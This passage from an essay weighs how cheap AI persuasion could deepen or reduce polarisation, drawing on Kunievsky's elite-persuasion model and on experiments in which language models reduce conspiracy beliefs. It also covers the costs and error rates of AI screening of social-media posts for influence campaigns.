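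Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position never moves opinion away from an even split, and often moves it towards one. Suppose 80% of people support a policy that the elite may later want to reverse. To reverse it, the elite would have to shift opinion by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 points if support were only 60%. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, as in Kunievsky's simulations, the smaller shift costs one-ninth as much. The elite therefore pays to keep the public divided in case it later wants a different policy, and it divides the public faster when persuasion is cheaper.

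When two opposed elites take turns in power, the current ruler's rival can also win over a divided public easily. The ruler may therefore raise support just high enough that reversing it would not be worth the cost to the rival. If the rival can afford a shift of 15 points, the ruler needs 65% support. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival can afford 30 points and the ruler needs 80%. If it becomes sixteen times cheaper, the rival can afford 60 points and no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, both elites then pull the public towards an even split. So a moderate fall in price can lead to more agreement, while a large one can lead to more division.

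The paper has no data on real rulers, and by "polarisation" it means only an even split of opinion, not hostility or extreme views. It also assumes that anyone who pays enough gets the shift they want. The field experiments on campaigning suggest otherwise, since campaigning hardly moved voters in general elections. Only the ruling side can persuade people in each period, so the model leaves out the competition between rivals that makes their efforts cancel out in the contest above. It is therefore more relevant to a government that dominates its country's media than to a foreign troll farm. The model also covers honest persuasion and schooling, as well as manipulation.

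### Defence gets cheaper too

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and answer each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

The same researchers confirmed the immediate effect with a newer model in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). A conversation with GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points for people who chatted about something else. A single message written for each person had an estimated 79% of the effect, so a defender may not need a conversation. The effect depended largely on evidence and reasoning. In a companion experiment with an older model, ordinary conversations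 reduced belief by 10.9 points, but those without facts or reasoned arguments reduced it by only 3.8. Of the people who started out thinking their theory was more likely true than false, only 23% thought the opposite after talking to GPT-5.2.

Defenders usually have to respond to a new story before much evidence is available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and within 8 days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect in the GPT-5.2 experiment. A plain list of the known facts did much less. Responding this quickly may still be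 too slow for some campaigns, since Storm-1516's stories got most of their attention in the first week.

Checking posts for manipulation has also become cheap. GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents to judge a TikTok comment, and at that price a platform could check 100 million posts a day for $100,000. But nearly all of those posts are genuine, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. Suppose 100,000 are fake, and the software catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine posts. It flags about 1.09 million posts, and only 8% of them are fake. If cheap AI raises the number of fakes to 10 million, about 90% of the flagged posts are fake, so the platform can act on them with more confidence, but it also misses a million fakes instead of 10,000.

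### Can defenders reach the people attackers reach?

A debunking conversation needs about as much computing as a manipulative one, and it is just as hard to get people to start one. If a defender could recruit believers through Meta adverts for $3.68 each, as Chen and colleagues did with ordinary users, and matched the GPT-5.2 result, it would cost about $17 for each person who stopped thinking the theory was probably true. But participants in the GPT-5.2 experiment came from a paid survey panel, and few committed believers would answer an advert that offered to correct them.

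None of these experiments tested whether a defender can find the people an influence operation has reached. In 2016 a very small group of Twitter users received most of the Russian posts, and an outside fact-checker cannot identify such people. The platform can identify everyone who received a false story and could show them a correction, although they might not read it.

People who believe a false story might also distrust whoever sends the correction. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested ChatGPT on people with mistaken beliefs about economics and found that it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. A correction from a government or company that believers already dislike could meet the same distrust, while the original story may have come from a friend or a favourite influencer. Boissin, Costello and colleagues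 found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that debunking works whether people take the AI for a human or know that it is an AI, so disguising it as a person doesn't seem necessary.

People who ask questions cost the least to reach, as when people searched Google for Storm-1516's stories. If a search engine or chatbot answers them well, no one has to spend money finding them. This reaches people who are curious or unsure, but those already convinced have less reason to ask.

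Defenders may also get help from the people they persuade, who may go on to post against the theory themselves. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. After a debunking conversation, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had much less effect on posting, even with the three models that raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

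The participants didn't publish these posts, so the result shows only what they said they would do. If real behaviour is similar, debunking would be especially useful against campaigns like Storm-1516, which depend on real people to repeat their stories. A defender who persuaded one influencer not to share a story could protect thousands of followers without having to find any of them.
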